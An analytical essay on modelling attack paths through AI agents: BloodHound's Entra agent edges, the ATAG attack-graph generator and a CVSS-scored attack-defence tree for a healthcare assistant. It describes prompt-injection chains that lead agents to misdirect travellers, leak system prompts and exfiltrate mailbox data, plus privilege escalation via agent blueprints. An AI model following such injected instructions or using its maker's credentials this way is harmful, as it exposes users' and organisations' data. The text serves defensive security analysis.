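In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, an agent often acts with credentials that don't belong to the person using it. The agent's maker, the person who built it, can connect it to another service with their own credentials. Microsoft confirms that the agent then uses those credentials for everyone who talks to it, and warns that this can expose too much data. The connected service receives what looks like a normal request from the maker, so it would not normally refuse it. The agent can therefore become a confused deputy even when all its settings are valid.

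According to Microsoft, the maker can instead require each user to sign in, so that the agent works with that user's access. An agent that runs without a user can act under its agent identity. The analyst therefore has to know which setting applies before drawing an edge out of the agent.

*Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) gives the technical name of only one of the extension's relationships, the edge AZAgent_ActsAs. The directions of the other edges follow from the rule that edges point towards further privilege.

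| What the analyst wants to know | Edge |
|---|---|
| Who may invoke the agent? | user → agent |
| Who may change the agent? | owner → agent |
| Which identity does the agent act as? | agent → maker's account (AZAgent_ActsAs) |
| Where does the agent send work? | agent → automated workflow → further workflow |
| Which blueprint does an agent identity inherit from? | blueprint → agent identity |
| What else can the agent identity reach? | agent identity → its service account in Entra |

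The last of these edges connects the new nodes to the existing map of Entra and Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, so an attack path can start at a chat window and end at a database.

The right to change an agent is usually more useful to an attacker than the right to use it. Shamir notes that a co-author may be able to rewrite an agent's instructions or change its tools while the agent continues to act as someone else. The extension's coverage list includes owners of Copilot Studio agents but not co-authors, so it's unclear whether co-authors have their own edge in the graph.

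### Employees and strangers who reach the maker's rights

In Shamir's main example, a low-privileged employee may use a Copilot Studio agent whose maker has access to sensitive Azure resources. The path is:

employee → agent → maker's account → Azure resources

The employee may have no Azure permissions. Each setting is reasonable by itself, because the employee needs the agent and the maker needs the resources. Someone reviewing the employee's permissions would find nothing wrong.

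This path is best read as an upper limit on access. The map includes everything the maker's account can reach, but an employee who can only send messages to the agent can do no more than its tools allow. If its only tool reads one list of office addresses, the employee gets only those addresses. The full path is much more realistic for a co-author who can add tools.

The danger is greater if the maker also turns off user authentication. Anyone with the link can then talk to the agent, and the agent still uses the maker's credentials:

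anonymous visitor → agent → maker's account → company resources

Public access may be intentional, for example when the agent answers customers' questions. Shamir points out that different teams may review public access and the maker's connection in different places, and each may approve the setting it reviews. Together, the two settings break the clean source principle, under which nothing privileged should depend on something less trustworthy than itself.

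Requiring users to sign in removes the edge from the agent to the maker. But the agent can then no longer give staff a narrow view of data they aren't allowed to open themselves, which may have been its whole purpose. The requirement also excludes anonymous customers, who have no account. According to a Microsoft notice republished by itelio, an IT services company, a setting scheduled for 25 August 2026 lets administrators block maker credentials across chosen environments. The setting is off by default, so it doesn't close the path until an administrator turns it on.

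### One blueprint and every agent beneath it

The blueprint holds the credentials for all its agents, so anyone who can add a credential to it can authenticate as any of them. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant. If one agent can read mail, another can edit contracts and a third can manage accounts, an attacker who adds a credential to their blueprint can do all three.

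Compass Security demonstrated this in a test tenant. The attacker started with a blueprint owner's account, added a new secret to the blueprint and authenticated as one of its agent identities. That agent had permission to assign roles, which the attacker used to make the owner's account a Global Administrator, with control of the whole tenant. Microsoft doesn't let agent identities hold the Global Administrator role, but this agent could still assign it to another account.

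Microsoft also blocks agents from receiving certain permissions, but its blocklist has gaps. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions and succeeded with 944. Six of those belonged to Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Entra, and the testers considered them powerful enough to threaten the most critical accounts. In one case, Microsoft had blocked a permission to change applications but allowed a similar one that can also add credentials to them.

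The testers also made about 460 attempts to change blueprints, blueprint principals and agent identities from different positions, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and holders of two administrator roles, Agent ID Administrator and AI Administrator, could make every change to a blueprint that the testers tried. A sponsor, the person whom Microsoft's system records as accountable for an agent, could only add more sponsors. An analyst who drew an edge from every sponsor to the agent they sponsor would therefore add many false paths.

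Deleting the agent identities wouldn't close this path. Compass Security found that a blueprint principal can always create new ones, even when no such permission is visible, and the new agents receive the inherited permissions. The attacker can therefore add nodes that didn't exist when BloodHound collected its data. Disabling the blueprint closes the path because Microsoft then stops all of the blueprint's agent identities from authenticating, but this also stops the useful agents. Datadog recommends limiting who holds the roles and permissions that allow changes to blueprints, which keeps the agents running.

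Some blueprints come from outside suppliers. The supplier keeps the blueprint and its credentials in its own tenant, and the agent identities are in its customers' tenants. An attacker who breaks into the supplier can authenticate as agents in every customer's tenant. A customer usually can't collect data from the supplier's directory, so the customer's map would probably leave out the supplier's employees and the accounts that control the blueprint.

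### Scoring a choke point

BloodHound Enterprise, the paid version of the program, highlights places where defenders could cut many paths. Microsoft uses the term choke point for nodes where paths meet, but BloodHound attaches its scores to "findings", which are usually edges that someone could remove. For an edge from u to v, where v leads to the most critical assets, the choke-point score is

score(u → v) = the number of principals that can reach u

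SpecterOps' *Graph view* calls this measure exposure. Exposure includes principals that reach u through intermediaries but excludes those already inside the critical zone. BloodHound also gives it as a percentage of all principals in the environment. A second measure, impact, is the number of principals an attacker could compromise by using the finding.

Neither measure includes the burden of removing the edge. Heat-ray was designed to estimate this burden from administrators' answers. BloodHound Enterprise lets administrators decide whether to fix a finding or record it as an accepted risk.

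A high score also doesn't guarantee that cutting an edge will help, for the same reason that one-at-a-time blocking failed in the directory game. If the same 40 employees can reach a maker's account through either of two agents, each agent's edge to the maker scores 40, but if only one edge is cut, all 40 can still reach the account through the other agent.

The vendor's performance figures have a similar weakness. SpecterOps' *See Your Enterprise Like an Attacker* claims that cutting one choke point severs more than 17,000 attack paths on average. An edge that 130 accounts can reach, with 131 routes onward to critical assets, lies on 17,030 paths (130 × 131). Cutting it may still protect nothing if those accounts can reach the assets another way.

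SpecterOps also claims that customers reduce their risk by 35% on average in their first 30 days. Organisations that have just bought a security product are probably paying more attention to security anyway, so the average doesn't isolate the software's effect. Both figures describe BloodHound Enterprise as a whole, and since the agent extension was still a preview in July 2026, they provide little evidence about agents.

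### Opening an agent to the public

A hypothetical case shows how the score can fail to reflect a large change in risk. Suppose a maker who can administer a company's most important Azure resources publishes an agent to 40 staff, and the agent uses her credentials. Nobody else controls those 40 accounts, and the agent doesn't count as a principal. The edge from the agent to the maker then has a score of 40, or 4.0% of the principals outside the critical zone if the company has 1,000 of them.

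The maker then opens the agent to the public. If a single node represents all anonymous visitors, the score rises only to 41, or 4.1%. But anyone with the link can now use the agent, instead of just 40 people, and the company can no longer identify or discipline most of those who have access.

The same agent can get different scores depending on how the analyst represents the strangers, and Shamir doesn't specify how the extension represents them. If the anonymous node doesn't count as a principal, the score stays at 40. Employees can open a public link too, so an analyst could also draw an edge from every principal in the company to the anonymous node, which would raise the score to 1,001.

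The change is clearer if we estimate the chance of a hostile user. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each employee's account in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker takes over at least one of the 40 accounts is 1 − 0.99^40, or 0.33. If there is also a 90% chance that at least one hostile stranger tries the public link, the chance of at least one hostile user rises to 1 − 0.67 × 0.1, or 0.93.

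A defender who ranked edges only by score would put the public agent below an internal one with 60 users and the same maker. On the same assumptions, the internal agent has a 0.45 chance of a hostile user, about half that of the public one. SpecterOps advises customers to consider severity and impact as well as exposure, and Shamir lists public agents that bridge to authenticated resources as a separate thing to look for. Defenders would do well to run that search separately instead of relying on the ranking to find such agents.

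### What a map of configured rights leaves out

The extension deliberately leaves some relationships off the map. It draws AZAgent_ActsAs only when it has confirmed that the agent doesn't use the invoking user's own access. Shamir argues that an attack graph is useful only if its edges have a defensible meaning, and so prefers to leave out relationships that the software can't yet collect reliably. This reduces false alarms, but it also makes the absence of a path weak evidence of safety.

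One of these gaps affects Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automated workflows. An agent can start a workflow that runs under somebody else's stored connection, and Shamir calls this a serious risk because the original user's identity may play no part in the decision. The extension doesn't yet draw the edge from a connection to the identity behind it, so a path through a workflow may stop one step before the account whose rights the workflow uses. The extension also covers only part of Azure AI Foundry, another Microsoft platform for building agents, and doesn't yet include the agents themselves.

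A more basic limitation is that the map records who may invoke an agent but not whose text the agent reads. Suppose the company keeps its agent private but lets it summarise incoming mail from suppliers. The score is still 40, but any stranger can now email a hidden instruction that could lead the agent to use the maker's rights. The map has no edge for this route because the stranger has no permission to invoke the agent. An analyst could add an edge by hand from "anyone who can send mail" to the agent, which would make the private agent look much more like the public one.

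Even with that edge, the map would not show how likely the agent is to follow a hidden instruction. An agent that follows one in 30% of attempts would get the same score as an agent with the same rights that does so in 1%. Switching to a language model that resists injection better would not change the map. Requiring a person to approve outgoing attachments probably wouldn't either, although that was by far the better of the two remedies in the payment-file example.

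## ATAG, an attack graph generator for multi-agent applications

BloodHound maps an agent's rights but has no edge for a hostile message that the agent reads. This gap matters more when an application contains several agents, because one agent's output becomes another's input, so text that misleads the first agent can reach the others. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates attack graphs for such applications. It extends MulVAL, an older program that derives attack graphs from facts and if-then rules.

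### How MulVAL derives a graph

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, wanted to know when flaws on separate machines add up to a route for an intruder. Scanners and administrators supply facts about the network, and MulVAL works out everything that follows from them. Each of its rules has the form

L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

which means that L₀ is true if L₁ to Lₙ are all true.

Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, give an example in which an attacker takes over a login server without using any software flaw. In slightly simplified form, the facts are:

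- The attacker is malicious.
- An employee is easy to deceive (MulVAL's word for this is "incompetent").
- She has an account on the server.
- The server runs a login service that anyone on the internet can reach.

One rule uses the first two facts to derive that the attacker has the employee's credentials. Other rules use the last fact to derive that the employee can log in over the internet. A final rule combines these results with the employee's account to derive that the attacker can run programs on the server.

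The graph has a node for each fact, an AND node for each use of a rule, and an OR node for each privilege that a rule produces. If the company removes any of the four facts, the attacker can no longer compromise the server.

Knowing which flaws an outsider can exploit can save administrators work. On a real network with 700 users, Ou and colleagues found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one gave an outsider a route to users' files. The other three required access to a workstation, which only trusted users had. The administrators patched the one flaw and avoided the reboots that fixing the others would have required.

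### Describing the agents

ATAG has four parts. The agent modeller turns a description of an application into facts about its agents and how they communicate. The vulnerability mapper adds facts about known attacks on the agents' language models. The graph generator runs MulVAL on these facts with new rules for agents, and the analyser lists and scores the attack paths.

The modeller can use six types of fact:

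| Fact | Meaning |
|---|---|
| inputAgent | The agent receives the user's request |
| outputAgent | The agent returns the final text or action |
| hacl | One agent communicates directly with another |
| dataFlow | One agent passes information to another indirectly, for example through shared storage |
| externalInteraction | The agent exchanges data with a website, database or mail server |
| execCode | The agent has a particular tool |

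ATAG covers the flow of text much better than BloodHound, but it covers rights far less. Neither case study lists any tools, and none of the published rules uses them. An agent that can delete a whole mailbox would therefore get the same graph as one that can only search it.

### A database of attacks on language models

MulVAL gets its data on software flaws from public lists. Gandhi and colleagues found no standard list for language models, so they started one, the LLM vulnerability database. They drew its 44 records, which cover 37 model versions, from three papers and their own tests. Each record lists the attack, the exact model version, the type of tool involved, the kind of harm, the severity and, where the source reports one, the attack success rate.

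One record describes Phantom Exfiltration, in which an attacker plants a single malicious file among the documents a model searches. It lists a 64% success rate against Llama 3 Instruct 8B, a small open model. Another record describes the researchers' own attack on GPT-4o-mini, which makes the model reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). This record lists no success rate.

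The mapper looks up each agent's model in the database and writes a fact for every relevant attack. The database has 44 records for 37 versions, so at least 30 versions have exactly one record each. If it has no record of an attack on a model, the mapper writes no fact, and the generator draws no path that depends on that attack. An untested model therefore looks as safe as one that has resisted a thousand attempts.

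MulVAL, by Ou and colleagues, lets an analyst insert hypothetical flaws to see whether the network would withstand them. An ATAG user could likewise assume that every untested model is vulnerable and then see which attack paths depend on that assumption.

### The trip planner

The first case study is an application that plans holidays. A city-selection agent reads the traveller's request, a research agent looks up hotels and sights on the web, and an itinerary agent writes the plan. All three run GPT-4o-mini.

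In the researchers' attack, an instruction in the request directs the research agent to a website that the attacker controls. Hidden text on the site recommends a particular place, and the itinerary agent then sends the traveller there. ATAG reaches this goal with three rules:

| Agent | What the rule needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| City selection | It receives the user's request; it doesn't sanitise its input; its model has a record for malicious link injection | Vulnerable to prompt injection |
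| Research | The agent before it is vulnerable to prompt injection; it contacts the internet; its model has a record for malicious external interaction | Vulnerable to excessive agency (doing more than its task requires) |
| Itinerary | The agent before it is vulnerable to excessive agency; it gives the user the result; its model has a record for malicious content retrieval | Vulnerable to misinformation |

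Each conclusion becomes a condition of the next rule, so the graph is a single chain. ATAG doesn't yet recommend mitigations or include their costs, but the rules show what different changes would do to the graph:

| Change to the application | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|
| Sanitise the traveller's request | Path disappears |
| Disconnect the research agent from the internet | Path disappears, but so does the agent's usefulness |
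| Move the itinerary agent to a model with no records | Path disappears, whether or not the model is safer |
| Filter web pages before the research agent reads them | No change |

The first and last rows are misleading. Even if the developer sanitises every request, the research agent can find the attacker's page through an ordinary search and be misled by it. The graph has no path for this because the second rule applies only if the city-selection agent is vulnerable. A filter on web pages could stop the attack, but adding one doesn't change the graph because the rule has no condition for it.

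An extra rule could fix this by treating any agent that reads outside material as a possible entry point. The modeller already records that the research agent receives data from the internet.

### The email responder

The second case study is an application that answers a user's important emails. An orchestrator receives the request and assigns work to four other agents. A fetcher retrieves messages, a categoriser sorts them, a prioritiser ranks them by urgency, and a drafter writes and sends replies. These agents also run GPT-4o-mini.

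Here the attacker is an outsider who only needs to send emails. One email makes the categoriser include its configuration in its output, which the drafter sends back to the attacker. This shows the attacker how the application works. Another email, presented as urgent, then leads the drafter to search the mailbox for confidential emails and reply with extracts.

The graph starts at the orchestrator and runs through the fetcher and the categoriser to the drafter. It has two harmful outcomes, leaking the agents' instructions and leaking the user's data. The trip planner's graph is a simple chain, but in this one the rule for the data leak has three conditions: the orchestrator is vulnerable to prompt injection, the categoriser can be made to miscategorise a message, and the drafter can leak instructions.

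This rule requires the attacker to do reconnaissance first. If the developer prevented the leak of instructions, the data leak would disappear from the graph too, even though an attacker who guessed how the application worked could skip the first message.

The entry point is also doubtful. In this graph, only the orchestrator can start an attack, because it receives the user's request, but the hostile text arrives through the fetcher. If the developer sanitised the orchestrator's input, the whole graph would disappear, even though a filter that checked only the user's request would not stop the emails.

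The facts printed for the two cases also contain mismatches. For example, the trip planner's itinerary agent appears under two names, which MulVAL would treat as two agents, and the email facts don't state which model the categoriser uses. The published graphs are complete, so the researchers probably ran the program on corrected facts. Anyone who writes facts by hand can still make similar mistakes, and a misspelled name can remove an attack path without causing an error.

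### Scoring agents and paths

ATAG gives each agent a risk score:

risk = number of interactions × attack success rate

The number of interactions is a rough substitute for impact, assuming that an agent with more connections can do more damage. If every attack in the trip planner had a success rate of 0.64, the research agent, which communicates with two agents, would score 1.28, and the other two agents would score 0.64 each. The score is only useful for ranking and isn't a probability. Gandhi and colleagues don't explain how to combine the success rates of several attacks on one agent. Multiplying them would make an agent with more known weaknesses look safer.

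All the agents in each case run the same model, so if the same success rate applies to each, their ranking depends entirely on how many connections they have. Counting all the connections in the email responder gives these results:

| Agent | Interactions | Score at a success rate of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 4 | 2.56 |
| Categoriser | 4 | 2.56 |
| Prioritiser | 3 | 1.92 |
| Drafter | 3 | 1.92 |
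| Fetcher | 2 | 1.28 |

The drafter and the prioritiser have the same count, although the drafter sends the stolen data to the attacker and the prioritiser plays no part in the attack graph. The count includes only connections between agents, so it leaves out the drafter's access to the mail server.

The other score is for paths. ATAG multiplies the risks of everything that a rule needs, then multiplies the result by a risk value for the rule itself. When several rules lead to the same goal, it uses the one with the highest risk. If we set the rules' own values to 1 and give all three attacks in the trip planner a success rate of 0.64, the path scores

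0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.26

This is only an illustration, because the 0.64 comes from a different attack on a different model. Gandhi and colleagues don't publish a numerical score for either case.

The method has a more serious problem in the email responder, where several branches depend on the same early steps. Let r be the success rate of every attack. The risks then build up as follows:

- orchestrator accepts the injection: r
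- fetcher retrieves the hostile email: r × r = r²
- categoriser gives in to pressure: r² × r = r³
- categoriser miscategorises the message: r² × r = r³
- drafter leaks the instructions: r × r³ × r = r⁵
- drafter leaks the data: r × r³ × r⁵ × r = r¹⁰

For r = 0.64, the data leak scores 0.012. But the list contains only six steps, so even if they were all independent, the correct figure would be r⁶, or 0.069. The score is about a sixth of that because it counts the early steps again for each additional branch that uses them. A Bayesian network would avoid this error by representing each step once.

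### Agents that share a model

The trip planner's 0.26 assumes that the three agents fail independently. If one hidden weakness determines the outcome of all three steps, the path succeeds with probability 0.64.

Some dependence between the steps seems likely when the agents run the same model. ATAG attaches each vulnerability to a model, so one vulnerability record can support steps at several agents, and an attacker can rehearse the whole chain on one model. But I would not expect complete dependence, because the agents have different instructions and each step in the trip planner uses a different attack. Gandhi and colleagues don't report how often the steps succeed together, so the chain's probability of success could be anywhere between 0.26 and 0.64.

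Testers can avoid the problem by measuring the steps in order. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) describes a trading system in which a research agent with limited rights writes reports for a trading agent that can buy shares. It models the attacks on the two agents separately. In the first, text from the web must make the research agent put a particular string in its report. In the second, an attack within a report must make the trading agent place an order. If the first attack works in 64% of trials, and 90% of the resulting reports make the trading agent place the order, the whole attack succeeds in 0.64 × 0.90 = 58% of trials, however strongly the two agents' failures depend on each other.

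Dependence also affects whether a developer should use several models. Suppose the three agents in the trip planner always fail together, and the developer moves one of them to an unrelated model with the same attack success rate of 0.64. The chance that the whole attack succeeds falls from 0.64 to 0.41, but ATAG's score stays at 0.26.

Using different models lowers the risk when an attacker must fool every agent in a chain, but can raise it when fooling any one agent is enough. When three agents each read outside mail and any of them could leak the same file, the chance of a leak would be 0.64 if they always failed together, but 1 − 0.36³ = 0.95 if they failed independently.

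### Success rates that vary and age

Multiplication also magnifies errors in the success rates. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which tests defences for agents from different organisations, reports unexplained swings of 10 to 25 percentage points in the share of attacks stopped. It treats them as noise, even though each result is an average over five models, five wordings and three repeats. If each of the three rates in the trip planner were wrong by 10 points in the same direction, the path's score could be as low as 0.16 or as high as 0.41.

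The rates also go out of date when a developer changes the model. If a new version halved the success rate of each attack on the path, the path's score would fall from 0.26 to 0.03. New attacks could raise it again. A known software flaw is usually either present in a version or absent, so an old record remains useful for anyone still running that version. An attack success rate also depends on the attacker's wording and the agent's instructions, so it may not apply to another application that uses the same model.

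For these reasons, a team that wants to rank its own paths would do better to run the attacks on its own application than to take rates from the database. The database is more useful as a list of attacks to try.

### People at the edges of the graph

MulVAL represents people as principals with accounts, and its rules can express that an attacker has taken over an account. ATAG's facts have no equivalent. The user appears only through the agent that receives the request and the agent that returns the result.

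ATAG's graph has no node for the attacker either. MulVAL's rules produce conclusions such as "this attacker can run programs on this machine", whereas ATAG's conclusions have the form "this agent is vulnerable". The graph therefore can't distinguish an attack that any stranger could make from one that requires an employee's account. In the trip planner example, the graph doesn't show how the attacker's instruction got into the traveller's request, which may be the hardest step of the attack.

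ATAG also can't show what people do to prevent harm. A traveller might check the address before going there, or a user might have to approve each email before the drafter sends it. The database has a category for tools that require human confirmation, but none of the rules uses it, so adding an approval step would leave the graph unchanged.

### Attacks without rules, and predictions without tests

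Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. This is weak evidence that ATAG would find other attacks, because they wrote its rules to describe those same attack scenarios. They wrote three rules for the trip planner and six for the email responder, and each set has its own definition of vulnerability to prompt injection. By contrast, Ou and colleagues tried to write general rules that would rarely need to change when someone reported a new flaw.

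MulVAL's history suggests that keeping the rules up to date will take a lot of work. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) says MulVAL's main limitation is that it considers only software flaws, not flaws in the design of network protocols. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications from 2005 to 2021 that mention MulVAL, but only 38 that extend it. One extension needed 54 rules just for attacks on networked 3D printers.

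Language models could speed this up. Stevanovic and Wachter used them to help write MulVAL rules for web security in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) and tested the results on 54 exercises. All 54 produced a graph with a path to the goal. On average, though, the graphs included only 53.7% of the types of flaw that the exercises required, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to those flaws. An analyst would still have to check the rules and discard most of the paths.

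MulVAL itself did badly in a realistic test. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, had two teams of security specialists attack 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations for two days. They then compared the results with MulVAL's predictions of where an attacker could gain full control:

| Prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share |
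|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

MulVAL rated 74 machines as possible to take over that nobody took over. Those predictions aren't necessarily wrong, since the teams might have succeeded with more time. The 34 successful attacks on machines it rated as impossible to take over are stronger evidence of error. The vulnerability scanner had missed the flaws that the attackers used, but adding those flaws by hand corrected only seven of the 34 predictions. In the other 27 cases, MulVAL treated the flaws as giving an attacker limited rights when they actually gave full control.

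ATAG has the same two weak points. Its list of flaws may be incomplete, and its rules may misjudge what an attack achieves. It doesn't seem to have had a comparable test or a new version since it appeared in June 2025. Stevanovic and Wachter mention it as related work, and *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), describes it briefly, but neither evaluates it. A useful test would apply the nine existing rules to an application the researchers hadn't seen when they wrote them, and compare the graph with the attacks a separate team managed to carry out.

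## An attack-defence tree for a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, model a medical assistant and include mitigations, their costs and human approval, all of which ATAG leaves out. They draw the possible attacks as trees, score each step on a standard scale for software flaws, and compare four packages of mitigations. The assistant is a representative design that nobody attacked for the study, so every result comes from the attack-tree model.

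### The assistant and the attacker's goals

The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, using health records where necessary. It has five parts:

- a web application, where people log in and type their questions;
- a healthcare platform, which holds the records;
- an orchestrator, which is an AI agent that plans the work, calls tools and stores intermediate results;
- external resources, such as translators and medical knowledge bases;
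- a language model, which writes the answers.

An attack-defence tree is an attack tree that also contains the defender's actions. *ADTool* (2013), which describes software for drawing such trees, explains them as a game in which each player can counter the other's steps at any node, so an attacker can also attack a defence. In an example from *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), an attacker hijacks the network's address system just to disable one of the defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi attach defences to the attacker's steps but don't describe attacks on those defences.

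Each of three goals has its own tree: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and preventing people from reaching the records in time. Each path in a tree has three parts. The preconditions are what must already have gone wrong, such as an attacker gaining control of a clinician's account. The execution is the attack they make possible, such as telling the assistant to ignore a patient's allergy. The impact is the harm at the root of the tree.

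This split lets one step appear in several trees with the same score. An attacker who takes over a clinician's session might change a treatment or steal a record, and the takeover is equally difficult in both cases. Only the impact differs, so Nagaraja and Bahsi add the impact score once, at the root. If they added it at every step, longer paths would seem to do more damage.

### Scoring a single step

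The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit, maintains it. Part of the rating is an exploitability score, which is higher for flaws that are easier to exploit:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Each letter pair stands for a metric with a small set of possible weights:

| Metric | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
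| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What rights the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

(The weights for privileges apply when a flaw's effects stay within one security domain, which Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout.)

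The easiest possible step scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. An attacker can carry it out over the network, under ordinary conditions, without an account or anyone else's help.

The analysis takes place before anyone has built the system, so most steps in the trees aren't known flaws in a particular product. For each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore look for a similar published flaw and copy its four values. If several flaws fit, they use the one that is easiest to exploit. If none fits, they adapt the values of the nearest one.

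They then combine the steps with these rules:

- For alternatives, take the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest one.
- For steps that the attacker needs jointly, take the lowest score, because the hardest step decides the outcome.
- For preconditions followed by execution, also take the lowest score.

A further adjustment sets the execution step's attack complexity to low if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and to high otherwise, including when there is a tie. The idea is that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the next step easier.

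### Working through the prompt-injection branch

The tree for interfering with medical procedures has five branches, one of which is prompt injection. In this branch, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the language model. There are five alternatives, all of which work over the network:

| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a user's log-in | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
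| Take over a user's device | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Be a malicious user | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Steal a key for the assistant's programming interface | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |
| Intercept a web session | High | None | None | 2.22 |

The attacker needs only one of these, so the preconditions score 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the execution step does too. The attacker can inject instructions directly, for example by typing them, or indirectly through a translator, a knowledge base or another tool. Both versions score 3.89. The path takes the minimum score, which is also 3.89.

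To turn this into a CVSS base score, the analyst adds the impact. C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Nagaraja and Bahsi treat a manipulated treatment as high damage to integrity, a rating with a weight of 0.56, and no damage to confidentiality or availability. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding the path's exploitability gives 7.48. The formula in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, published by the US standards institute NIST, always rounds up to one decimal place, so the base score is 7.5, which CVSS classes as "high".

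The base score of 7.5 depends on one of the five preconditions, which assumes that an attacker can take over a user's device without an account and without the user doing anything. If the user first had to open an infected file, that precondition would score 2.84, and so would the five together. The base score would then be 6.5, which CVSS classes as "medium".

### What the mitigations change and what they cost

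In these trees, a mitigation leaves the step in place but changes one or more of its four metrics, and the analyst recalculates the path. For example, two-factor log-in with a security key raises the privileges required from low to high.

Nagaraja and Bahsi give each mitigation a cost level from 1 to 4, based on engineering work, infrastructure, day-to-day operation and inconvenience to users. A level 1 measure is a small configuration change that one engineer can make and users won't notice. A level 2 measure adds a light service or a minor extra step for some users. A level 3 measure needs several teams and causes noticeable friction. A level 4 measure is an organisation-wide programme that significantly changes how people work.

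Their package for the preconditions contains six measures:

| Precondition | Mitigation (cost level) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen log-in | Two-factor log-in (3) and short-lived session tokens (2) | 2.84 | 0.71 |
| Device takeover | Tie each session to an approved device (3) | 3.89 | 1.62 |
| Malicious user | Limit rights by role (2) | 2.84 | 1.23 |
| Stolen key | Narrow what each key permits (2) | 2.07 | 0.90 |
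| Intercepted session | Stronger encryption and certificate checks (2) | 2.22 | 1.62 |

For the execution step, the proposed guardrails change or restrict the text the model receives. One normalises unusual characters and wording, which can break a carefully constructed attack. Another keeps instructions and data in separate fields. A third blocks text meant to override the assistant's rules. These guardrails raise the attack complexity to high. A separate measure requires a person to approve actions that could have serious consequences.

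These are the results for the whole branch:

| Mitigations | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' devices only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add text guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and add human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

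Protecting devices alone achieves little because the attacker can steal a log-in instead. Hardening all the preconditions also lowers the score for the execution step, even though that step hasn't changed, because three of the five preconditions now have high complexity.

The cost column makes hardening all the preconditions look no more expensive than the device protection alone (2–3 compared with 3), even though the hardening includes that protection and five other measures. Nagaraja and Bahsi set out to find the largest reduction per unit of cost, but this can't be calculated from their cost levels. A level 4 measure costs more than a level 2 measure, but the levels don't show how much more. The budget in the directory game worked because every block counted as one unit.

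*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* offers a more useful comparison by calculating a Pareto front, the set of options for which a defender can make attacks more expensive only by spending more. A hospital could use this to see how much more expensive attacks would become as it spent more on defence. It would need the defender's actual costs, but the paper notes that current research on these trees usually assigns values only to the attacker's actions.

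The maximum rule can also hide the benefit of a measure. Short-lived tokens alone would reduce the score for a stolen log-in to 1.62, the same as the hardened device and session steps. Adding two-factor log-in would reduce it further, to 0.71, but wouldn't change the branch's score. A hospital that went by the branch's score would leave out two-factor log-in to avoid a level 3 project, but stolen passwords would then be more useful to an attacker.

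Fixing this one branch wouldn't lower the score for the goal either. Three other branches for interfering with medical procedures also score 7.5: poor separation of users' sessions, errors in the orchestrator, and tampering with the language model. Nagaraja and Bahsi publish a second set of mitigations for the orchestrator, which reduces that branch to 5.3. Under their maximum rule, the goal would still score 7.5 until the hospital had dealt with the other two.

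### How the model treats human approval

Human approval changes user interaction from "none" to "required", which multiplies the execution score by 0.62 / 0.85, or 0.73. Requiring the attacker to have an ordinary user account has the same effect because the weights are the same.

This CVSS metric records whether someone other than the attacker must participate for the attack to succeed, according to the FIRST definition quoted in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023). A typical case is a victim who has to click a link. The metric was not designed for a clinician who reviews prescriptions. The attacker needs her participation too, but her job is to stop the attack. The score is the same whether she reads each proposal carefully or approves everything.

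Once the hospital has hardened the preconditions, adding approval raises the cost from level 3 to level 4 without changing the path's score. Approval reduces the execution step's score from 2.22 to 1.62, but the preconditions already score 1.62, so the minimum stays the same.

Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as a practical advantage because the minimum shows which part of the path is the bottleneck, so a team can avoid adding two controls for the same reduction. They still recommend approval as a last resort for actions with serious clinical consequences, and say it improves operational safety even though the score doesn't show it.

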